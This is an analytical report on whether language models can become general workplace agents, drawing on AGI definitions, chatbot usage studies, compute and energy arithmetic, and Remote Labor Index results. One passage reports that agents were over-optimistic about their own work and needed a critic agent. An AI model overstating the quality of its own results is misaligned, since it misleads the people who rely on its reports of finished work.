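# The Case That Language Models Are Far From General Workplace Agents, and the Compute and Energy Limits on Near-Term AGI

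## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match people across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, mainly with language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People disagree about how soon they will succeed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five years earlier in the year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sceptics think this is much too soon. They argue that language models are improved search tools and can't replace workers, that each new generation improves less than the last, and that chips and electricity will run short before AGI arrives.

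### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or send an email on its own.

To make an agent out of a language model, a developer puts the model inside an ordinary program that runs a loop. The program gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, such as web search, a way to run code, or control of a mouse and keyboard. The model then produces either a finished answer or a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools. If it produces a request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on all of the text. An agent that chases unpaid invoices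 might repeat this loop fifty times as it opens the accounts, matches payments to customers and drafts the reminders.

Repeating steps lets an agent take on longer tasks, but it also gives errors more chances to spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors go uncaught, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Agents that check and repair their own work do better, and much recent progress has come from improving this ability.

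A general-purpose workplace agent could take over most of what an office worker does, across occupations, with no more supervision than a person needs. An agent can fall well short of this and still be very useful. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, describes such agents, which take instructions over Slack and make large changes to code on their own.

### The drop-in remote worker

The best-known picture of such an agent comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner posted in June 2024, after he had left OpenAI and founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", though Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that the essay relied on a lot of speculation and projection. Aschenbrenner (2024) reached that date by extending three trends. Compute, the amount of calculation that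 goes into a model, was growing by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together, the first two trends increased "effective compute" about tenfold a year.

He called the third trend "unhobbling": removing the obvious handicaps that keep a model from using the ability it already has. Scaffolding, the program around the model, was one of his examples. On a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while an agent with scaffolding solved between 14% and 23%. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.)

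Aschenbrenner thought chatbots lacked three things they would need to become co-workers. The first was onboarding, since GPT-4 was like a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, who has not read the company's documents or met the team. The second was the ability to work for long stretches. He reckoned that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amounted to a few minutes' thought, while millions would amount to months. The third was the ability to use a computer as a person does, with video calls, email and ordinary software. A model with all three would be close to what he called a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could take on as it would a new employee, and which would message its colleagues and work on its own for weeks to finish a project.

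He was less certain than his critics sometimes suggest. He wrote that developers might run out of good training text and that there was "a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might matter only as much as the internet did. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

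Two years later, the forecast has partly come true and is partly undecided. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the essay against evidence from mid-2026. It rated the growth in effective compute "on track" but left AGI by 2027 "open" because agents were strong at coding but had not shown they could carry out research from start to finish. Stronger models have come out since. Of the missing ingredients, computer use and the ability to work for long stretches have clearly arrived in some form. Onboarding is harder to judge because it depends on the firm as well as the model.

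### What counts as AGI

Older tests of general intelligence often required a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, wondered when a machine would be able to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee (Columbia Engineering, *What's AGI and why are AI experts skeptical*). Computers got better at mathematics while robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs, and the common definitions of AGI changed. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

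Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, uses a definition of this last kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

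Hassabis defines AGI differently, as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test" that very few human experts would pass. Kanchwala describes it in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* as training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

The same model can therefore count as AGI under one definition and not another, and much of the disagreement over dates is between people who have different systems in mind. Suppose a future model beats most experts at most computer tasks. It meets Mollick's definition but not Wozniak's, because it has no hands, and it does not meet Hassabis's if it cannot come up with a new theory. It may also fail as a drop-in remote worker, because Aschenbrenner's agent spends its day messaging colleagues and Mollick's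 definition excludes dealing with people. A system that passed the Einstein Test could also fail as a remote worker if it never learned whom to ask for the budget figures.

In November 2026, after trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick said that present models "almost" meet the easiest of these definitions, and he calls what they have reached "Jagged AGI". In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced in April 2025, he had already applied the phrase to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which he thought superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough that it took human expertise to identify those areas. The phrase builds on an earlier idea, the "jagged frontier" between what AI does well and what it does badly, which people cannot easily guess. Guessing wrong can make their work much worse. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* cites an experiment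 in which AI improved skilled workers' performance by as much as 40% on tasks inside the frontier, and lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on a task outside it.

The tasks that models do well and badly have changed since then. Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard into a game console from a single prompt and wrote six games for it, though Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing so. When he told it to launch a business that would need twenty minutes of his time a month, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and designed a newsletter for equipment salespeople. He would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and he doubted that it could do so consistently. When he had it recreate a famously hard literature course, the first version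 was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem in minutes once he complained, but it hadn't caught any of them itself.

These are one enthusiast's trials, with no scoring or comparison group, so they are weak evidence of how often the model fails. They do show that its failures now involve poor taste and judgement more than wrong facts. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* described the difficulty well in 2025. Its author was sure that current AI lacked something and suggested memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but admitted to not really knowing what was missing.

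### Ability and adoption, tasks and jobs

Firms may have good or bad reasons for not giving a model a task it can do, so a model's capabilities are a separate question from its adoption. To find the good reasons, Tim Dettmers, a professor who builds coding agents and once worked in factory automation, suggests timing each step of the work as people do it now, then again with the agent. An email might take a minute to read and half a minute to answer. With an agent, someone still has to guide it, read the draft and correct it. If that takes half a minute, the agent has saved no time, however well it writes. But a ten-hour task that becomes 10% more automated takes nine hours, and if it recurs every week, the time saved soon outweighs the effort of setting up the agent.

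Other obstacles come from people. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that many of the company's staff connect ChatGPT to Slack, and that their colleagues really dislike it when a co-worker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do for the co-worker. This is an anecdote, but Brockman has good reason to want the opposite to be true. The task is the same whether the co-worker or ChatGPT asks, and so is its technical difficulty, meaning how hard it is once the goal, the inputs and the authority to act are given. But the organizational difficulty is higher when ChatGPT asks. This is the part that comes from other people: who knows what, who may decide, and who must be asked or told.

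This is also why an agent can succeed at many of the tasks in a job without being able to do the whole job. If an agent can do eighteen of the twenty things an accountant does, the firm still needs an accountant, who may now serve more clients than before. Most benchmarks test tasks, and even the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents whole freelance projects, starts from a written brief, after someone has found out what the client wanted.

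Aschenbrenner saw that adoption of models lagged behind their abilities, and he predicted that their economic effect would come suddenly. He thought models short of a drop-in worker would take a lot of tedious integration, so firms would still be integrating them when drop-in workers arrived. If he is right, weak adoption figures are poor evidence that AGI is far off. But we would also see weak adoption if AGI were far off, so the figures give neither side much support.

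### The three claims and how they fit together

The strong version of the claim that language models are search tools is that they only find and rearrange what people have already written. That was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster grades her own predictions for the year, mentions dozens of esoteric theorems proved by AI. The weaker version is that models can produce new work, but somebody still has to choose the problem, supply the context and check the result. Workplace tests can provide evidence about this version because it concerns workers.

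The plateau claim concerns the speed of AI progress, and it drew on two OpenAI releases in 2025, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, that many users found underwhelming. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, written days before he joined Anthropic, Carlini (2025) took GPT-4.5 as a possible sign that each tenfold rise in spending would bring only a slight improvement, but he gave equal room to the possibility that progress would continue. By contrast, *Hurtling through 2026* is by a forecaster whose January 2026 prediction of how long a software task AI could handle already looked too cautious by early March.

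The claim about physical limits concerns the chips, memory and electricity that models need. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues from "the physical reality of computation", and Hassabis said in April 2026 that compute was the biggest bottleneck. This differs from claiming that there is a limit to how capable language models can become. Carlini observes that nobody can cite a law of nature for that claim. Physics explains why a taller tower will never reach the moon, but the limits people have proposed for language models have been assumptions, and models have passed several of them. Money can also run out. Carlini compares this to NASA, whose share of the US federal budget rose about fortyfold in seven years and then fell by half within five.

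A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Dettmers, for example, doesn't expect AGI, but he thinks agents should already be writing more than 90% of code and text.

The claims do their work in combination, and a toy calculation shows how. Say that AGI is D steps away, that progress runs at r steps a year, and that in T years a shortage of chips or power cuts that speed to a quarter. If D is no more than r × T, AGI arrives in D/r years and the shortage comes too late to matter. Otherwise it arrives after T + 4(D − rT)/r years. With invented numbers, and the shortage always four years off:

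| Steps to go (D) | Steps a year (r) | Arrival without a shortage | Arrival with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 years | 28 years |
| 10 | 2 | 5 years | 8 years |
| 3 | 1 | 3 years | 3 years |

In the top row, where models are far from the goal and progress is slow, the shortage adds 18 years. If progress is twice as fast, it adds three years, and if models are instead closer to the goal, it adds none. So even if every number in the physical argument is right, it cannot establish a long delay without the other two arguments.

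The toy model leaves out the fact that nobody has an agreed unit for the distance to AGI. It also does not account for the claims being partly dependent on each other, since a shortage of compute would slow progress, and slow progress might discourage the investors who pay for compute. A shortage would also limit how many copies of an AGI anyone could run once it arrived.

### Compute and power in small sums

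Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip that can do 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP a second would do about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, which has 86,400 seconds, if it ran at full speed throughout.

Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) per token of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand of these chips, running at a plausible 40% of full speed, would finish in about 17 days.

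Inference, which means running the trained model, takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so 30 billion such answers would use as much compute as training did. An agent that works through a million tokens on a project uses at least a thousand times as much compute as one such answer, so 30 million projects would be enough to match the training compute. Agents that work on long projects shift a good part of the demand for chips from training to inference.

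A watt measures the rate at which a machine uses energy. If each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 1,000 watts, then 10,000 chips draw 10 million watts, or 10 megawatts. This is the data centre's IT power, which excludes cooling and other overhead. A watt-hour is the energy used by drawing one watt for one hour. Drawing 10 megawatts for about 17 days (417 hours) uses about 4,200 megawatt-hours.

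Doubling the number of chips would halve the time for the same training run and use the same number of watt-hours, but the chips would need 20 megawatts during the run. A developer in a hurry is therefore likely to be limited by the available power, which depends on power stations and grid connections, well before the cost of energy becomes a problem.

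## What usage records show about chatbots as search tools

Calling a chatbot a search tool can mean that it works by retrieving and blending material from its training data, or that people use it mostly to look things up. Sceptics often move from one claim to the other without distinguishing them, though people could use a very capable model mainly to find recipes.

### The argument that models only retrieve

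Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, said in 2023 that language models appeared to behave like "compressed search engines". On this view, training compresses a large body of text into the model's parameters, and a prompt retrieves something close to what that text contained. Howard thought this was very powerful, but he also saw models fail at simple stacking puzzles that require trying a move and undoing it, unless the training data contained something similar.

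Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls what language models do approximate retrieval. A database returns an exact record, whereas a language model builds a likely text piece by piece, and the result may match no record. If the model has seen enough similar problems, this can look like reasoning. To tell the two apart, Kambhampati and colleagues replaced the ordinary words in block-stacking puzzles with arbitrary ones, leaving the logic unchanged. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and almost none of the reworded ones. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, solved about half of the reworded puzzles.

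François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, explains this in terms of interpolation. A curve drawn through known points can be used to estimate the values between them, but it is unreliable far outside them. A model trained on most of the internet has points nearly everywhere, so it can handle many tasks, but it performs poorly on tasks unlike anything in its training data.

The economist Askitas (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*. He compares language models to the autoregressive models that economists use, which predict the next value in a series from earlier ones. No such model could have predicted the fall of nearly 30% in Volkswagen's share price in 2015, because the cause, the company's cheating on emissions tests, was in nobody's data. In the same way, he argues, a language model cannot learn an idea that nobody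 has yet expressed. Models do write new sentences, but Askitas replies that a fitted regression also produces values that were not in its data, and they still lie close to the line.

The analogy fits pretraining better than later training, in which developers reward a model for answers that pass a check, whether or not anyone has written those answers before. An agent can also try an approach and switch to another if it fails, which a regression line cannot do.

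The claim of "interpolation" is also hard to test. Nobody has defined the limits of the training data in advance, so a sceptic can describe any success afterwards as a blend of things the model had read. A fair test needs a question whose answer was definitely not in the training data. Open problems in mathematics come close, since experts have searched for the answers and failed to find them.

### Two answers nobody could look up

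Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, however you arrange n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

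The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space around each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

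Literature search does not explain this case, because there was no published solution to find and the conjectures suggested the wrong answer. In the autumn of 2025, a sceptic could still fairly say that mathematicians were using chatbots as a better Google Scholar, to find results that someone had already published.

The model probably combined known techniques, as a sceptic might point out, but mathematicians do this too. If combining known techniques can settle a problem that had been open for eighty years, then the fact that models work this way no longer shows what they are unable to do.

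The mathematical results show that models can overcome very high technical difficulty, at least sometimes, but they are not evidence about organizational difficulty, because the problems had none. Both conjectures fit in a sentence or two, everyone agrees on what would settle them, and an expert can check a proposed answer. Failed attempts use up only compute, and a finished proof does not show how many there were. By contrast, a manager might ask for a plan to get customers to pay on time without saying how many of them she is willing to annoy. The reason the largest customer pays late may be known only to a colleague in sales, and nobody can take back a rude email.

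### What people ask ChatGPT for

The economist John Quiggin's experience supports the claim that people use chatbots as search tools. In *Not so Deep Thoughts about Deep AI* (John Q, 2025), he described replacing Google with Kagi, a search engine that answers questions in prose with links, and trying OpenAI's DeepResearch, which writes reports from what it finds on the web. He saw DeepResearch as search plus summary, and rated its reports as highly as those of a competent research assistant. An expert on a family of wasps commented on the post that almost everything DeepResearch had told him about the family was wrong or equivocal.

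Quiggin expected no radical change from any of this, but he thought a good assistant would need a couple of days to do the same job. So even if a model is only a search tool, it can do some of the work people used to pay an assistant for.

The best evidence from 2025 on how people in general use chatbots is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A small version of GPT-5 sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, since a message like "10 more" means nothing by itself. To protect privacy, no researcher read the messages, so the team tested the classifier against human judgements on a public collection of chats. The sample covers only personal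 plans, not company accounts, and excludes minors, people who were not logged in, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their chats.

The shares of the main topics changed a good deal within a year:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

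"Seeking information" means asking for facts that are the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Chatterji and colleagues consider it a very close substitute for web search. "Practical guidance" is tailored to the person, such as a training plan for a particular runner. Looking things up in the narrow sense made up about a quarter of messages. Adding practical guidance brings the total to just over half, but a traditional search engine could not have written the runner's training plan.

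The team also sorted messages by what the user wanted. Over the whole period, 49% were Asking (seeking information or advice to help with a decision), 40% were Doing (requesting output, such as a draft or code), and 11% were Expressing (seeking neither). Asking covers more than search, since the team's examples include how to create a quarterly budget. Still, the trend supported the sceptics' case. Asking and Doing were level in July 2024, but by late June 2025 Asking led by 52% to 35%. Users also seemed more satisfied with the answers to Asking messages, judging by what they wrote next.

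The mix is different for work-related messages, which made up 27% of messages in June 2025. Of these, 56% were Doing and 35% were Asking, and writing was the largest topic, at about 40%. In the full sample, about two thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate or summarise text the user had supplied. Polishing an email, for example, is not search, but it does not replace the person who wrote the email either.

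*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked a national sample of US workers which of the ten main tasks of their occupation they did with AI, and compared the answers with the task labels that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had given to chats. The four sources agreed poorly, with every pairwise correlation below 0.4. A classifier is usually given the chat but not the user's job, so it assigns generic tasks, and a lawyer who fixes a contract and a scientist who tidies up a paper are both labelled as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were labelled "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation whose official task list includes it.

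Gathering information was another of these catch-all tasks, so chat logs can make work look more like search than it is. The problem lies mainly in matching chats to the detailed tasks of occupations, however, and the broad categories hold up better. Bick and colleagues note that their own earlier surveys also had writing as the most common use. (David Deming is a co-author of both studies, so this isn't a quarrel between camps.)

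The same caution applies to a figure in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*. Of the work messages that OpenAI could tie to an occupation, 43.5% concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. Some of these users are surely doing work they would once have taken to a specialist. Others may be doing tasks that have always been part of their own job but are classified under another occupation.

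### From asking to handing over

The Anthropic Economic Index is a regular series of reports on how people use Claude, whose users are more technical than ChatGPT's. It divides conversations into automation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, in which the user and the model work on the task together. Asking Claude to translate a document counts as automation, and so does asking it to edit an email and then to make it more casual. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up about half of use on its chat site and 77% of business use through its API, which lets firms build Claude into their own software.

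Anyone expecting a steady march towards delegation will be disappointed by what came next. When Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from a week in February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly on the chat site, and automation had fallen sharply in the API. People who had used Claude for at least six months were also much less likely than newer users to issue an instruction and leave Claude to it. They preferred to go back and forth, and their conversations succeeded more often, by about four percentage points after allowing for differences in task, model and country. (Claude itself judged what counted as a success.)

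A sceptic could argue that this gap reflects the judgement of the people who know the tool best, and it might. But they also brought harder work, and people who had tried Claude and given up on it were no longer counted. The gap may also reflect the kind of person who signs up early.

Anthropic (2026) reports that by June 2026 a growing share of Claude sessions were long agentic tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, and Cowork, a similar product for other office work. Its researchers labelled what each conversation in chat and Cowork had produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. In conversations about work, documents and reports accounted for 20% and explanations for 9%.

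They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much Claude had decided on its own. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the gap came from users delegating more on the same tasks. Blog posts are the clearest example. Producing one took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code.

None of these records shows whether the model took over work that a person used to do. The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about this in July 2026 for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). They asked whether AI now did all or nearly all of any of ten common office tasks that the respondent or their team had previously handed to a colleague or contractor. One in five respondents named at least one such task. Data analysis came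 up most often, named by 7.1% of respondents, while 5.7% named reading documents for work and 5.3% named keeping records.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that people use AI only to look things up, but it is easy to read too much into it. The 20% have handed over at least one task, which could be a small part of their week, and the survey relies on self-reports. Reading documents for a colleague also involves some searching. Among workers who design software or computer systems, 10% said that AI did all or nearly all of that task, and for the other nine tasks the share was below 7%.

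The respondents kept about two thirds of AI's output with minor changes or none, but about one in six of the tasks they did with AI took longer than before. Epoch AI concludes that tasks are moving between people and AI, which falls short of automating whole jobs.

### Why frequent search is weak evidence about ability

What people do with a tool depends on what they need, what they know it can do and how its maker has packaged it, so usage alone doesn't show what the tool can do. Many people use spreadsheets to keep lists, for example, though spreadsheets can also calculate. When Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on Sonnet, its mid-range model, users left more to Claude in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, by 0.26 points. Because the model class was the same, much of the difference must come from the product and the people who choose it.

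A category's share of messages can also fall while the number of messages in it grows. People on ChatGPT's personal plans sent about 450 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later. Sceptics are right that the share of "Doing" messages, which ask ChatGPT to produce something, fell from roughly 46% to 35% over about the same period. But the number of these messages rose more than fourfold, from some 210 million a day to some 910 million.

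Counting messages further overstates how much people use chatbots for search, because delegating a task takes few messages. A user who writes a blog post over 13 rounds sends 13 messages, while one who delegates the whole post sends one. Some of the heaviest delegation also happens outside the chat window. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help shrank in their data partly because programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex. Their sample ends in June 2025, before GPT-5 and later releases.

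People may also use chatbots to look things up because they tried to delegate work and the model failed. A log of successful lookups would look the same whether or not this had happened. Inferring ability from usage would require a record of which tasks people tried to delegate and how those attempts turned out. Anthropic attempted something like this in its January 2026 report and found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would have taken a person longer.

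## The Remote Labor Index, a test on paid freelance projects

Chat logs rarely show when people tried to delegate work and then had to do it themselves. The Remote Labor Index counts such failures by giving agents projects that freelancers have already completed, mostly for paying clients. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Scale AI said the researchers chose freelance work because it gave the clearest view of what agents can do on their own.

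### How the test works

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They also found some projects elsewhere online and commissioned a few more. After discarding incomplete and unsuitable projects, they had 240 left in 23 categories, including video, architecture, 3D modelling, audio, games and data analysis.

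The freelancers reported spending over 6,000 hours on these projects, which were worth about $144,000. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median was 11.5 hours and $200, because a few projects were very large.

The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need teamwork, physical labour or conversation with the client, and those whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes most writing projects, because AI could already do many of them. Excluding writing lowers the scores, while excluding teamwork and client conversation probably raises them. A score of 40% therefore does not mean that agents can do 40% of remote work.

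Each project consists of a written brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief, the files and a list of file formats that the judges can open. In the 2025 tests, it also had instructions not to ask questions, and it worked alone until it submitted something.

Three people compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The team had tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

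In the first round, judges took 11 minutes per comparison on average and agreed 94.4% of the time. Judges who reject almost everything will agree on most projects anyway, so the high agreement rate is only limited evidence that they judged well. It is more reassuring that the researchers checked every success again and found no wrongful rejections when they re-examined results from 50 random projects.

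### Redesigning an apartment

One client wanted to redo a bathroom and refurnish an apartment. The agent gets a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. It has to produce three bathroom designs, each with a 3D model and at least three realistic pictures, one from above. It also has to produce six furniture layouts, choose one, and draw separate plans of its lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The scanned plan is in metres, but the client wants the furniture layouts in feet and inches.

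The professional reported spending 22 hours on this, according to the Epoch AI review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Much of the difficulty is in keeping everything consistent, since a wall moved in one drawing has to move in all the others.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* showed three newer models' attempts at the project. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Claude Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and 3D model of the three, but its work still failed because a client would not have accepted it as finished.

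### The first results and the sceptics' reading

In October 2025 the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so Manus had succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. One of them was a pair of Halloween adverts for Facebook. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects each, GPT-5 completed four and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. Most of the agents' successes involved audio, images, written reports or code for interactive charts.

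Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the judges' written comments from about 400 evaluations into types of failure:

| Problem | Share of results affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete or malformed | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes |
| Technical faults | 17.6% | Corrupt or empty files |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes from one view to the next |

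The shares add up to more than 100% because one result could have several problems. The researchers traced many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. An agent could catch an empty file by opening it before submitting it, but it cannot fix a childlike drawing unless it can see the problem.

These results helped sceptics make their case. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, said that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". That was a fair description of the agents' performance on these projects, but the projects included little writing, and the agents had only an hour for each. Producing a result cost $2.34 on average.

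The automation rate was also a poor predictor of future performance. When judges compared two agents' results directly, the newer model's work was usually closer to what the client wanted, even when both had failed. The rate did not reflect this improvement because it counts a near miss as a failure.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The scores up to July 2026 come from the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

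| Date | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

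Early reports, including Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explained that this figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers could finish.

Small differences in the table, such as the single project separating Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra, mean little. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score near 40% by six points in either direction, but Fable 5.2 leads by 20 points. The 97% failure rate is more than a year out of date as a description of current agents.

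### Better models or better tools

The testers also changed the agents' tools during this period, so the rise does not measure progress in the models alone. In the first round, GPT-5 completed four projects using typed commands but only two using a screen and mouse. Brand and Burnham thought none of the original setups suited the work well. For example, Photoshop does not run on the Linux computers that some agents used, and the agents that made videos with Google's Veo 3 were limited by its trouble with text.

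The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI then installed more software and allowed much more time. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75%, so a lack of software and time was not the main reason for the low scores.

By July 2026 the testers had made much larger changes. Agents could now work for up to 24 hours, with more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip for the projects that needed one. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, and OpenAI's ran in Codex, a similar tool. The testers had found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so they added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision.

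The center did not report running an older model in the new setup, so the scores allow only a rough estimate of the new tools' effect. Opus 4.6 scored 4.2% in an earlier setup, and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the new one. If Opus 4.8 is at least as capable as Opus 4.6, the new tools could have at most doubled Opus 4.6's score. The further rise to 15.8% came from replacing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 in the same setup. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because its tokens cost more.

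This estimate treats the two effects as separate, but they probably aren't, because a model that can act on criticism benefits more from having twenty-four hours and a critic.

The November scores are clearer evidence that the gain came from the model. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. If it used the same tools for both, nearly all of the 23-point gain came from the new model. Extra effort does not explain the gain, since Fable 5.2 ran below its highest effort setting.

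Whether the model or the software around it has improved matters for the claim that models have stopped improving, but not to a client who needs a floor plan.

### Why models did better on GDPval

Models came close to professionals much earlier on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. Experts wrote its 1,320 tasks to represent 44 occupations in nine large industries. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a spreadsheet of prices and health standards that the model has to find online. Other experts compare the result with a professional's, without being limited to a checklist. Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents, in February 2026:

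| Test | Kind of work | Information supplied | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | Only what the task needs | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | Much more than the task needs | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design and multimedia | Only what the task needs | 29 hours | 4% |

The GDPval score is for GPT-5.2 Pro, which beat the professional on 60% of tasks and tied on 14%. The other two scores are for Opus 4.6.

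The amount of context a test supplies may explain part of the gap in scores between GDPval and APEX-Agents. In APEX-Agents, the relevant documents are mixed in with duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients, so the agent has to work out what matters. But the messy files may not be the main reason for the lower scores, because the test's designers also deliberately made the tasks harder for models, and another model grades the answers against a list of facts.

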